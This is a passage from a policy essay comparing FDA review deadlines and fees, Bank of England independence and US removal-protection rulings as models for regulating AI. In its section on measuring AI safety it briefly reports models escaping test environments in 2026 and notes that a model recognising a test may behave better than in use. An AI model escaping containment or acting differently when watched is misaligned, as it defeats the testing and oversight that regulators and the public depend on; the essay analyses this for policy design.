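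The researchers then followed 337 of the drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. For those approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds ratio was 3.27 for a new black-box warning and 6.92 for a safety withdrawal. It was 1.54 for the discontinuation of a dosage form, such as one strength of a tablet, but this could have been due to chance. The researchers adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status, the number of existing drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. This partly addresses the objection that reviewers simply take longest over the riskiest drugs, although no adjustment can cover every difference between drugs.

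The 2011 study also suggests how a deadline could do harm. Reviewers settle the label, including the warnings and which patients should not take the drug, near the end of the process. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff reported rushing to finish labels. The drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to have gone before an outside advisory committee. A hurried review could therefore leave a good drug with an inadequate warning, as well as lead to the approval of a bad one.

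### Later studies

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Nardinelli re-analyse the 2011 study and argue that it contained data errors and ignored obvious alternative explanations. With cleaned data and additional controls, they found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". In another study, the same three researchers and two FDA colleagues examined more than 200 drugs submitted from November 1997 and launched before 2010. As Mezher (2017) reports in *FDA Officials*, they found that how close an approval came to its deadline did not predict later black-box warnings or withdrawals. The FDA has an obvious interest in these conclusions, though it also holds the best records.

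Nicholas Downing and colleagues also found a link between deadlines and safety problems in 222 new treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* summarises their results. Safety problems were 1.9 times as frequent among treatments approved near a deadline (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). But they were less than half as frequent among treatments that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, which suggests that speed itself was not the danger. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggested that reviewers can finish sooner when an application contains clearer evidence of safety.

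The studies differ partly because they counted different things. Downing's team included minor problems as well as serious ones, and found at least one for 32% of the treatments. Having so many cases makes a real difference easier to detect, but that difference may matter less. The FDA study of more than 200 drugs covered only 11 withdrawals and 30 new warnings, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The evidence that deadlines change when the FDA approves drugs is much stronger than the evidence that they make its decisions worse. A modest effect on safety is still more likely than none, because the one large study by outsiders that used a broader measure also found one.

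### Shorter reviews and more staff

By 2001 the average review took 19 months, 14 fewer than in 1991. A drug that prevents 1,000 deaths a year would prevent almost 1,200 more if it arrived 14 months earlier. BIO, which represents companies that benefit from fast reviews, credits the fee law with largely ending the "drug lag", in which Americans waited longer than people elsewhere for new medicines. Patients who need the drugs also benefit from fast reviews, but some of their advocates had second thoughts. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who regretted helping to "unleash drugs with well-documented toxicities onto the market".

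Whether a deadline saves lives overall depends on how much time it saves and how much risk it adds. Suppose a deadline gets a drug that prevents 300 deaths a year approved two months earlier, saving 50 lives. Suppose the rush also raises the chance of a serious safety problem by ten percentage points, as the corrected 2008 figures would imply if the deadline caused the whole difference. The deadline then causes more deaths than it prevents only if such a problem kills more than 500 people on average. Few drugs are that dangerous, but some of the withdrawn ones had millions of users. Vioxx, a withdrawn painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, was one of the drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline.

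The fees also pay for staff. The FDA's drug review programme used 5,153 staff-years of work in fiscal 2025, up from 4,461 four years earlier. The total rose in 2025 even though the centre that reviews most drugs used 41 fewer staff-years than the year before. The agency's headquarters used 123 more, and the centre for vaccines and other biological products used 96 more.

Some of the fee money went unspent. The 2025 fees included an amount for extra reviewers to handle a growing workload, but the main drug centre had filled only one of its four new posts by the end of the year. The FDA's total reserve of fee money rose from $297 million to $414 million.

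### Who pays and who is judged by speed

Critics of the 1992 law often combine two complaints, that companies pay their own regulator and that others judge the regulator by its speed. The law introduced both at once, so comparing drugs from before and after 1992 cannot separate their effects. The deadline studies can, because a company pays the same application fee whether approval comes in month seven or month ten, so the fee cannot explain any extra problems in drugs approved in month ten. These studies therefore provide evidence about speed targets, but almost none about whether payment makes the FDA lenient.

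Better evidence about speed comes from places where no formal deadline applies. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.64% of them, more than double the average for any other month. Approvals in the United States also surged in the week before Thanksgiving but not before Lunar New Year, while the Asian countries showed the opposite pattern. None of these regulators has a formal year-end quota, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. The researchers conclude that officials like to finish pending work before a break.

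Drugs approved in these surges had more reports of harm, including deaths. Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that the rush causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They did not count the patients who benefited from earlier access, and they accept that a rush could do good if regulators are normally too cautious. Their results suggest that abolishing formal deadlines would not end hurried decisions, because approvals would still be easier to see than harm, as with the British approval scores.

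The evidence that payment itself influences decisions is mostly indirect. Fees fund most of the work, and the industry helps negotiate how the agency will spend them. But a company owes the application fee when it applies, whatever the FDA decides. The agency pools the money, so no company pays for its own reviewer. An extra approval brings in little more money over time, because a formula fixes the total the FDA aims to raise and the agency sets the annual fees to match it. These rules weaken the FDA's incentive to please a particular applicant, but it still has an incentive to keep the industry as a whole willing to support the next renewal.

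Fee exemptions offer a possible way to test whether payment makes the FDA more lenient. In fiscal 2025, companies paid the equivalent of 68 full application fees, while applications equivalent to about 51 more were exempt, mostly because the drugs treated rare diseases. If payment did lead to leniency, the FDA would be stricter with exempt applicants than with similar paying ones. Researchers would have to account for the different diseases, and the test would still miss any influence that benefits the whole industry.

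### Keeping the levy without the rush

The FDA could keep its fees and change how others measure its speed. Under the present goal, an application one day late counts the same as one a year late. Suppose the agency has ten applications and finishes nine on time. If a reviewer takes two extra weeks to check one of those nine, the share on time drops from 90% to 80% and the agency misses its goal. If the goal were an average review time, the same two weeks would raise the average by only 1.4 days. Reviewers would then have less reason to rush in the last month, or to neglect a drug once it was late. Companies would be somewhat less certain of the decision date, which matters when they hire sales staff or raise money.

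Cohen and colleagues also suggest that regulators could spread approvals more evenly over the year, or put some drugs approved in busy periods into a "holding tank" for a second review before final approval. The holding tank would delay useful drugs too, so it makes most sense for drugs that could do the most harm.

Other reforms would reduce the influence of the companies that pay the fees. Congress could make the fees permanent, so that thousands of jobs no longer depended on a renewal every five years. It could also have a body without industry members set the performance goals, and guarantee that missing a goal would never reduce the fees. If the fees were permanent, however, Congress would have less occasion to review the programme, and a bad arrangement could last longer.

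### An FDA for AI

Some advocates of stricter AI rules want a regulator modelled on the FDA. The AI Now Institute discussed the idea with a group of experts and concluded that the FDA's greatest strength is its power to keep products off the market until it approves them. Fines do much less to change the behaviour of the largest technology companies, for which they are "little more than a budget line". The institute also points to the FDA's powers to ban individuals from the industry for misconduct and stop suspect imports at the border.

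The institute's first difficulty is deciding where such a regulator's authority would begin. The FDA's approval power applies when a company wants to market a drug, but many companies build AI systems only for their own use, and others adapt systems they bought. If building an AI system for internal use were enough to fall under the regulator's authority, Walmart would be regulated as an AI company. A rule that applied only at the point of sale would also have missed the break-ins of summer 2026, because some of the models involved were unreleased. The FDA reviews experimental drugs before companies test them on people, so an AI regulator closely modeled on the FDA would also need some control over internal AI tests.

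The courts are another obstacle. AI companies could argue that choosing training data or blocking certain answers is editorial judgement, which the First Amendment protects. In June 2024 the Supreme Court also ended the rule that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. A law on a fast-changing technology will contain ambiguities, so the institute recommends that Congress expressly authorize a new agency to interpret them.

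The institute treats the FDA's fees as a warning about regulatory capture. It argues that companies gain leverage over a regulator that has to account to them for how it uses their money. It goes too far in describing reviewers as paid from a particular applicant's fees, since the FDA pools the money. Its concern about the negotiations is better founded. It also worries about staff who move between the agency and the industry. Scott Gottlieb joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as FDA commissioner. But strict limits on such moves could keep out the experts an AI regulator would need most.

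The comparison between drug and AI regulation is weakest on evidence. Before a company applies to the FDA, it usually spends five to ten years testing a drug on people, and about 90% of the drugs that enter these trials are never approved. The FDA approves the rest for particular diseases and doses, with warnings for particular patients. A general-purpose AI model has no single use to test and no agreed equivalent of a clinical trial. Developers who release a new model every few months would also press for a review deadline of weeks. If AI reviewers worked as the FDA's seem to, they would be most rushed at the end of a review, when deciding which uses to forbid and what to warn people about.

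## The Bank of England: a measurable inflation target and a second-rank growth objective

The FDA may need years to learn that it approved a drug too quickly, and even then it has only a few warnings and withdrawals as evidence. A central bank can check its performance every month, when statisticians publish the inflation rate. The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, has such a measure for only one of its two jobs, setting interest rates to keep inflation near 2%. Its other job is supervising banks and insurers through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which succeeds when no important firm collapses. Ministers who want growth have reason to press the Bank on both jobs. They gave up control of interest rates in 1997, but in 2023 Parliament told the supervisors to pursue growth as well.

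### Why governments break good promises

A plan is time-inconsistent when it is the best plan today but its makers will later have good reason to abandon it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of houses on a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, so the government announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once people live on the plain, protecting them makes sense. Builders expect this, so they build, and the government pays for the defences. A law against building there would have avoided the expense.

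The policymakers here are competent and far-sighted, and each decision is the best one available when they make it. The trouble, according to Kydland and Prescott, is that nothing makes future policymakers consider how their choices affect what people do now. Before 1977, as Fischer (1988) recalls, the case for binding rules looked weak, since an official with discretion could always choose whatever the rule would have required. Kydland and Prescott showed that discretion itself changes how people behave. They had originally set out to prove that governments could plan an economy with optimal control, the mathematics engineers use to steer machines.

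Their best-known example is inflation, which Robert Barro and David Gordon developed further in 1983. In a common textbook version, the policymaker tries to keep this loss as small as possible:

L = ½aπ² + ½(y − yₙ − k)²

Here π is inflation, measured from its ideal rate, and y is the economy's output. The natural level of output, yₙ, is what the economy produces when inflation turns out as people expected. The policymaker would like output to be higher than that by k, and a is how much the policymaker dislikes inflation. Output depends on how far inflation exceeds the expected rate, πᵉ:

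y = yₙ + b(π − πᵉ)

Surprise inflation raises output because workers and firms have already agreed wages, so higher prices make it profitable to hire. The policymaker takes expectations as given and raises inflation until a little more would do as much harm as good:

aπ + b[b(π − πᵉ) − k] = 0

But people understand the policymaker's temptation, so on average they expect the inflation they get. Setting πᵉ equal to π leaves

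π = bk/a

and output equal to yₙ. Economists call bk/a the inflation bias. The public suffers it every year and gets no extra output in return.

Suppose a is 0.5, b is 1 and k is 2, with everything in percentage points. The bias is then 1 × 2 / 0.5, or 4%.

| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output compared with natural level | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policymaker promises zero inflation and keeps the promise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 |
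| The public believes the promise and the policymaker breaks it | 0% | 1.3% | +1.3% | 0.7 |
| The public no longer believes the promise | 4% | 4% | 0% | 6 |
| The policymaker keeps a promise that nobody believes | 4% | 0% | −4% | 18 |

Breaking the promise benefits the policymaker only once. If people then expect 1.3% inflation, the policymaker's best choice is 2.2%, and if they expect 2.2%, it is 2.8%, and so on up to 4%. At 4%, inflation is higher than anyone wants, but returning to zero without first regaining the public's trust would cause a recession.

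In this model, k represents growth pressure. If ministers become twice as ambitious for output, inflation doubles to 8% and output stays where it was. Because the pressure does not raise output on average, economists of very different politics could agree to take control of interest rates away from ministers.

That part of the argument does not carry over to AI safety. Relaxing a rule may really bring a useful product to the public sooner, so the regulator has a benefit to weigh against the risk. The flood plain is a better comparison. Suppose a government promises to ban any AI model that crosses a risk threshold, and a developer then spends $5 billion training one that does. The government must now either waste the investment or allow the model with expensive precautions, and it may well choose the second. A developer who expects this will train the model. Bank rescues follow the same pattern.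 A government may swear never to rescue a reckless bank, but when one is about to bring down others, a rescue usually costs less than letting it fail. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists bank supervision, along with inflation and taxation, among the fields where time consistency matters most.

### Delegating to someone more cautious

In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving control of interest rates to an official who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, if the official's a is 2 instead of 0.5, the bias falls from 4% to 1%. The official does not need to promise anything, because everyone knows what the official will want to do.

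The drawback appears when an unexpected shock hits the economy. Suppose a shock would raise output by 3% in half of all years and lower it by 3% in the other half, and nobody can tell in advance which. The official can offset part of the shock by letting inflation move, which leaves a share of a/(a + b²). A more cautious official offsets less of the shock.

| The official's dislike of inflation (a) | Average inflation | Fall in output after a bad shock | Average loss, using the public's own a of 0.5 |
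|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the same as the public's | 4% | 1% | 7.5 |
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 4.5 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 3% | 6.5 |

The public does best with the official in the middle row. An official who cared only about inflation would eliminate it but do nothing to soften recessions. Rogoff also found that, in general, the ideal official is more cautious about inflation than the public, but not infinitely so. The remedy also depends on ministers being unable to dismiss or overrule the official in a recession, when they would most want to.

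Britain adopted a version of this in May 1997, when Gordon Brown, the new chancellor, gave the Bank operational independence over interest rates. The government still chooses the target. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below it, the governor has to write the chancellor an open letter explaining why. Inflation below the target counts as a failure just as much as inflation above it, so the target also discourages excessive caution.

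The target has not kept inflation at 2%. In an annual report on his work, Governor Andrew Bailey (2026) gave a rate of 1.7% for September 2024, a peak of 3.8% in the summer of 2025 and 3.4% that December. The Bank expected inflation to be close to target from April 2026, but a war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, and in July Bailey acknowledged that inflation had not come down to target. No one can tell from a single month's figure whether bad policy or bad luck caused a miss, but anyone could see that the Bank had missed its target, and the governor had to account for it in public.

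### Do independent central banks have lower inflation?

The classic evidence is *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers. They scored the central banks of 16 rich countries for independence, on criteria such as who appointed the governor and whether the bank had to finance government deficits, and compared the scores with inflation from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which were near the bottom of the scale. Growth and unemployment had no clear connection with independence, as the model predicts. Output did not swing more in the countries with independent banks, contrary to Rogoff's prediction.

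A comparison of sixteen countries cannot prove that independence caused the difference. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and a public that hates inflation might both vote for governments that avoid it and demand an independent central bank. In the 1990s, the economist Adam Posen similarly argued that the financial industry's opposition to inflation explained both low inflation and central bank independence, and that a law on independence would do little in a country without such a lobby.

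Changes within one country are harder to explain by the public's dislike of inflation. In the weeks after Brown's announcement in 1997, the inflation rate implied by British government bond prices fell by roughly half a percentage point, but the British public had not come to hate inflation in that time. Investors may have been reacting partly to what the decision revealed about the new government, but that reaction was also an effect of giving up control.

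More recent work mostly supports the link. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) studied over 100 developing countries, a group the early studies had largely ignored, and found lower inflation where the law gave central banks more independence. Thomas Drechsel (2024) measured political pressure itself. He used archives to count American presidents' contacts with officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and used Richard Nixon's campaign for lower interest rates before the 1972 election to work out which contacts amounted to pressure. Such pressure was followed by a lasting rise in prices but not in output. The estimate depends heavily on one president, but it is close to a direct test of Kydland and Prescott's prediction.

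### A growth objective for bank supervisors

British bank supervisors have had to consider growth before. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks until 2013, had a legal duty to have regard to Britain's competitive position. When the FSA reviewed its role in the 2008 collapse of Royal Bank of Scotland, it listed political pressure for a "light touch" among the reasons its supervision had been weak. Parliament left competitiveness out of the PRA's duties when the PRA replaced the FSA, then restored it ten years later in a different form.

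The PRA's primary objectives are to keep the firms it supervises safe and sound and to help protect people with insurance policies. It already had a secondary objective to facilitate competition, and a 2023 amendment to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* added another. While advancing its primary objectives, the PRA must "so far as reasonably possible" act in a way that also facilitates the economy's international competitiveness and its growth in the medium to long term. This objective ranks below safety, but it requires the PRA to act to support growth, whereas the growth duty on other British regulators only requires them to consider growth.

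Suppose supervisors judge that a certain kind of bank is safe enough with £12 of its owners' money behind every £100 of loans, and they are choosing between requirements of £11, £12 and £15. The growth objective cannot justify £11, because that would sacrifice safety. It favours £12 over £15, because £15 would make loans more expensive and the supervisors do not think it is necessary.

The protection depends on the judgement that £12 is enough. Parliament has never fixed how safe a bank must be, so supervisors who wanted to please a minister could lower their estimate to £11 and still comply with the law. In the winter of 2025–26 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches over the financial system as a whole and also puts stability first, concluded that banks' overall capital could fall by one percentage point. It may well have been right, but if it was wrong, the ranking of its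 objectives would not have prevented the mistake. A second protection leaves supervisors less discretion. The PRA may pursue growth only "subject to aligning with relevant international standards", which for banks means the Basel standards that supervisors from the main financial centres agree together. AI does not yet have comparable international standards.

### Measuring the secondary objective

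Each year the PRA publishes measures of how it has served growth, some of them agreed with the Treasury. In the third set, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) reported that it had decided every application on time in the year to February 2026. It authorised eight new firms and refused none, while a ninth applicant withdrew. It handled 1,250 applications from senior managers and refused none, though applicants withdrew 31. It had also deleted 37 reporting forms. In a survey, 95% of the firms that replied said they had an effective relationship with the PRA, but only 56% thought its approach made Britain an attractive place to do business.

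The list also includes measures of safety, which ministers did not ask other regulators for in their letter on AI. Large British banks had capital worth 14.7% of their risk-weighted assets, and smaller ones 18.1%. Both had more than enough cash and easy-to-sell assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. But nothing on the list measures how much the PRA's actions contributed to economic growth.

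Baroness Noakes, who chairs the House of Lords committee on financial regulation, made this complaint in a March 2026 debate, telling peers that the measures cover little beyond the regulators' paperwork and that there was still no evidence of whether growth would follow (Hansard, *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report) Debate*, 2026). She urged ministers and regulators to give up "the comfort blanket of operational efficiency". The minister replied that the reporting was among the most comprehensive in the world and promised new deadlines for authorisations. The Treasury plans to cut the time limit for deciding a new firm's complete application from six months to four. The PRA had warned in its own report that it would be unwise to aim for 100% on time, because some cases are too complex. Studies of the FDA's deadlines would suggest the same.

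The committee's inquiry, published in June 2025, had been the fullest review of the objective. Linklaters' *House of Lords Committee finds the FCA and PRA* quotes its main finding, a "deeply entrenched culture of risk aversion" at the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority. The head of the insurance broker Marsh McLennan told the committee that regulation cost at least six times as much in Britain as in the firm's next most expensive country. Witnesses were franker in private. One industry leader passed on a colleague's fear that public criticism would bring an "enforcement punishment beating later", which is a reason to read the PRA's flattering survey results with care. Lord Vaux, a member of the committee, agreed that regulation had become too cautious after 2008 but warned against overcorrecting. Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2026) records that he also had some sympathy for the regulators,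 because politicians who tell them to accept more risk will still blame them when something goes wrong.

Regulators don't have figures that settle how financial regulation affects growth. David Bailey, a senior PRA official, said in his July 2026 speech *The role of research in Prudential Regulation* that he had no definitive answers on the question. The same month, Andrew Bailey defended the existing rules in *Growth and regulation* on the grounds that they make financial crises rarer and milder. British national income per head grew by 2.0% a year between 1990 and the 2008 crisis and by 0.6% a year afterwards. Supporters of strict rules can blame the slowdown on the crisis, while opponents can blame the rules that followed it. Covid, Brexit and the war in Ukraine also affected growth in the later period.

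Ministers have left growth as a secondary objective in law while pressing regulators to do more for it. In October 2026 John Healey, the chancellor, wrote to the Financial Policy Committee asking for quick action on the capital changes and for ideas to help people buy homes. Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026) reports that the letter kept financial stability as the priority and asked the committee to be open about any conflict between stability and growth. The PRA also has a new head, Katharine Braddick, whom Rachel Reeves chose while chancellor. Norman (2026), in *Braddick sets out banking watchdog vision with £2bn overhaul*, reports that she joined after four years at Barclays and was seen as the outsider against an internal candidate. In October she named resilience, growth, innovation and transparency as her four priorities for the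 next decade. She also said that regulation rarely decides whether an economy grows. Nothing so far shows that she is less careful than her predecessor, but Rogoff would have advised a chancellor to choose somebody more cautious than the government, and Reeves had spent the previous year complaining of too much caution.

### The Revolut meeting

The best-known test of the Bank's independence as a supervisor came in July 2025. Revolut, a London financial technology company, had applied for a full banking licence in 2021 and received a restricted one in July 2024, which capped its total deposits at £50,000. Reeves wanted the PRA to complete the approval. According to The Independent's *Rachel Reeves and Andrew Bailey clash over blocked Revolut meeting*, which relied on a Financial Times report, she tried to arrange a meeting of Treasury officials, Revolut and the PRA, and Andrew Bailey stopped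 it because he feared political interference in supervision. The Bank would not comment. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Denies Conflict With Government Over Revolut Banking License* reports that in August Bailey denied a "falling out" with the government.

A chancellor may reasonably ask why a decision is taking four years, but a meeting about one applicant, with the applicant present, would have required supervisors to discuss their doubts about the company in front of the minister who wanted it approved. Bailey could refuse because the law gives licensing decisions to the PRA, and because few agency heads have the standing of a governor of the Bank. The head of a small AI testing body who refused such an invitation might soon lose the job.

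Revolut got its full licence in March 2026, about eight months after the dispute. It already had 13 million British customers, according to LBC's *Revolut launches UK bank after long-awaited all-clear from regulator*. Outsiders cannot tell whether the pressure sped up the PRA's decision or made the PRA more careful. Ministers have since turned to legislation, where the governor has no veto. City AM reports that the King's Speech of May 2026 included a bill to loosen ring-fencing, which makes large banks keep ordinary customers' accounts separate from their investment business.

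### Why AI safety has no inflation rate

Inflation is unusually well suited to a published target. Prices change all the time, so there is new evidence every month. Government statisticians collect that evidence, so the Bank does not measure its own performance. People broadly agree on what the inflation figure means, and it can be too low as well as too high.

A catastrophe caused by AI, such as an attack on a power grid that kills thousands, would be a rare event, and the yearly count of such catastrophes has been zero. That count contains very little information. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is p every year, and one year's luck does not affect the next. The chance of ten clear years in a row is then (1 − p)¹⁰. To find the highest p that ten clear years leave open at 95% confidence, a statistician sets this equal to 5%:

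(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

So a decade without a catastrophe is not enough on its own to rule out a yearly probability as high as about 26%.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly probability still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The problem is worse for real AI systems, because the calculation assumes that the risk stays the same. Ten years without a serious incident while models were weak would be poor evidence about the risk from strong models in the eleventh.

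By the same arithmetic, a minister who weakens a rule will probably avoid blame. Suppose the change raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 3%. The chance of a five-year parliament without one falls from 95% to 86%. No catastrophe is still by far the most likely outcome, and if none occurs, the minister can point to faster growth and a perfect safety record.

Bank supervisors have a milder form of the problem. Commentators often described the run on Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, in September 2007 as the first on a British bank since 1866. Because collapses are rare, supervisors track the strength of a bank's defences instead of counting them, but this can also mislead. In July 2007 Northern Rock told shareholders that it had capital to spare and raised its dividend by 30%. It failed because it relied on borrowing from markets that suddenly stopped lending. Its capital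 ratio was accurate but measured protection against a different danger. The cash measure on the PRA's list exists largely because of failures like this one.

### What an AI regulator could count instead

An AI regulator could likewise try to measure something that happens more often than catastrophes, most obviously near misses. Aviation regulators study aircraft that come too close to each other, because collisions are too rare to learn much from. For AI, a near miss might be a model that gets out of a test environment, as several did in the summer of 2026, and does no lasting damage. If a regulator recorded 40 of these one year and 20 the next, chance would be unlikely to explain the drop.

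But such a count depends on how many near misses companies report. Suppose there are 40 in one year and companies report half of them. The government then promises not to punish companies that come forward, and the next year they report 90%. If the true number falls to 30, the published number rises from 20 to 27, and safety appears to have worsened when it has improved. A regulator under pressure could also lower the count by narrowing the definition. New York's law already leaves out most escapes in which nobody is hurt. To be informative, the count would need a fixed definition, inspectors to check for unreported cases, and some adjustment for how much people use the models.

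Reports of harm are easier to verify than near misses, but small harms may have different causes from large ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had relied on its personal injury rate to judge safety. That rate mostly reflects falls, cuts and similar accidents, and it had been improving while the equipment that could explode got worse. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it judged the risk from biological weapons by counting complaints about bad chatbot advice.

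Capability tests come closest to the inflation rate in speed, since testers can repeat them on every new model. But they measure what a model could do in the wrong hands, which a regulator does not control. If models get better at biology, the score rises even under an excellent regulator. A fairer measure would be how many hours a skilled team needs to get round a model's safeguards. Developers would train their models to do well on any published test, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does in use. Similarly, Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, noticed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tended to break down once officials used them to control the money supply. Testers would need to keep some tests secret and replace them often, which would make scores harder to compare from year to year.

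Risk thresholds can deal with the flood-plain problem if a law fixes the threshold and the restriction before anyone has spent money on the model, but they don't show whether a regulator is succeeding. Once the law is in place, the regulator could publish how many models crossed a threshold and how long it took to restrict them. The weak point is the measurement, as it is with bank capital. Someone has to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, and a developer, or a regulator whose head wants to keep the job, may lean towards deciding that it hasn't.

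Of these, measures of defences, such as the hours it takes to break a safeguard or the share of reported flaws that developers fix within a month, seem the most useful. A cautious regulator and a hurried one would produce visibly different numbers within a year. But the numbers could not show that the overall risk was low, and an outside body would have to compile them, as statisticians outside the Bank do for inflation.

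### A central bank for AI

Few people have made detailed proposals for an AI institution modelled on a central bank. In a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman suggested an international board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, through which central banks, finance ministries and regulators look for dangers to the world's financial system. Their board would watch for comparable dangers across the whole AI system, as central bankers do in finance, but would have little power to give orders.

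*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) argues that the teams at AI labs that check models for danger should have independence like the Federal Reserve's. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, a president can dismiss them only for cause, and the bank funds itself with interest on government securities instead of money from Congress. At OpenAI, the chief executive appointed the group that decided which warnings reached the board, its membership changed every year, and nothing protected its members from dismissal. Caputo proposes that the board ratify appointments, that members have protection from removal, and that the company set money aside for their work whether or not the company grows.

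The proposal would make it harder for an executive to suppress a warning. But OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and had to take him back within days, so a company's internal rules may not hold in a serious dispute. Caputo accepts that outside regulation would still be necessary. The plan would also give the safety team a central bank's protection without an equivalent of its inflation target, so the board could not easily tell a careful team from an obstructive one, or from one that had stopped trying.

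The democratic objection is that voters cannot remove central bankers. People tolerate this partly because the job is narrow. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out conditions for such delegation. They are that legislators can state the goal clearly and check whether the agency has met it, that society's preferences are fairly settled, that politicians have trouble keeping their promises, and that the agency does not make large choices about who gains and who loses. Setting interest rates meets these conditions reasonably well, although it does move money between savers and borrowers. Deciding whether to hold back an AI model that could both speed up medical research and help somebody make a weapon meets only the condition that politicians have trouble keeping their promises.

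Britain's arrangement for inflation offers a partial answer, because elected ministers choose the target and the Bank decides only how to reach it. Parliament could likewise decide how much risk from AI the public should bear and leave an agency to judge individual models. It could legislate, for instance, that the yearly chance of an AI accident killing 1,000 people must stay below one in 10,000. But the agency would have to estimate that chance itself, and even a century without such an accident could not confirm that it had kept within the limit. In practice its staff would be choosing how much risk to accept, which was meant to be Parliament's decision. Parliament could at least require a letter like the governor's open letter. Whenever the agency allowed a model that had crossed a threshold, its head would have to explain the decision to Parliament in writing within days, while legislators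 could still act.

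## American proposals after the Supreme Court ended removal protection

The governor of the Bank of England could turn down the Revolut meeting partly because no minister can dismiss him for doing so. American reformers long hoped to give an AI regulator similar protection by putting it under commissioners whom a president could remove only for misconduct. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled out that design for federal agencies that make and enforce rules, except the Federal Reserve. People who want a federal AI regulator must now protect it in other ways or give part of its work to bodies outside the government.

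### The ruling in Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission. The 1914 law that created the commission lets a president remove its members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump accused them of none of these, but told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which followed a 90-year-old precedent about the same clause.

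*Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) arose after President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a Republican member of the Federal Trade Commission. The Supreme Court had held nine years earlier that presidents may dismiss executive officials at will, but it unanimously made an exception for the commission. It reasoned that the commissioners did not exercise executive power, because they worked partly like a legislature, filling in the details of laws, and partly like a court. Congress later created dozens of agencies on this pattern, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

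In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices overruled the precedent that had protected members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. The commission uses that power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them. The majority also argued that voters should know whom to blame when officials use their power badly, and that an agency protected from the president often becomes more dependent on Congress instead. Some evidence supports the last point. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 1993 to 2001, said members of Congress constantly threatened to cut the agency's budget when it regulated aggressively.

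The court decided *Trump v. Cook* the same day, by five votes to four. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, for alleged cause. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the ruling as narrow, based on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) explains that the Federal Reserve's protection rests on a historical tradition of independent monetary policy. That tradition goes back to the two national banks Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. A new AI agency has no comparable history. Caputo's plan for protected safety teams inside AI companies is still possible, because the loss of removal protection applies only to government officials.

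Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, warned that the other safeguards of independent agencies would lose their force. A president can get around a party-balance rule by firing every commissioner from the other party. The president can also cut fixed terms short and reduce a commission to its chair. The Federal Trade Commission was designed for five members and had two on the day of the ruling. In *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects lawsuits against the fixed terms and party-balance rules themselves.

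Scholars disagree about how much the ruling changes in practice. Notice & Comment's *Legal and Practical Independence after Slaughter and Cook* argues that the effects may be limited, because politics already shaped most independent agencies. Older figures support this. Presidents Bill Clinton and George W. Bush took an average of 20 months to obtain a majority of their own party on a commission, and the commissions then tended to follow their lead. On that evidence, removal protection delayed a new president's control by less than two years. But it also kept a few members of the other party on commissions, where they could publish a dissent when the majority went too far. For an AI agency, losing those dissents may matter more than losing the delay, because outsiders see little of how officials test a model.

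### What Congress can still build

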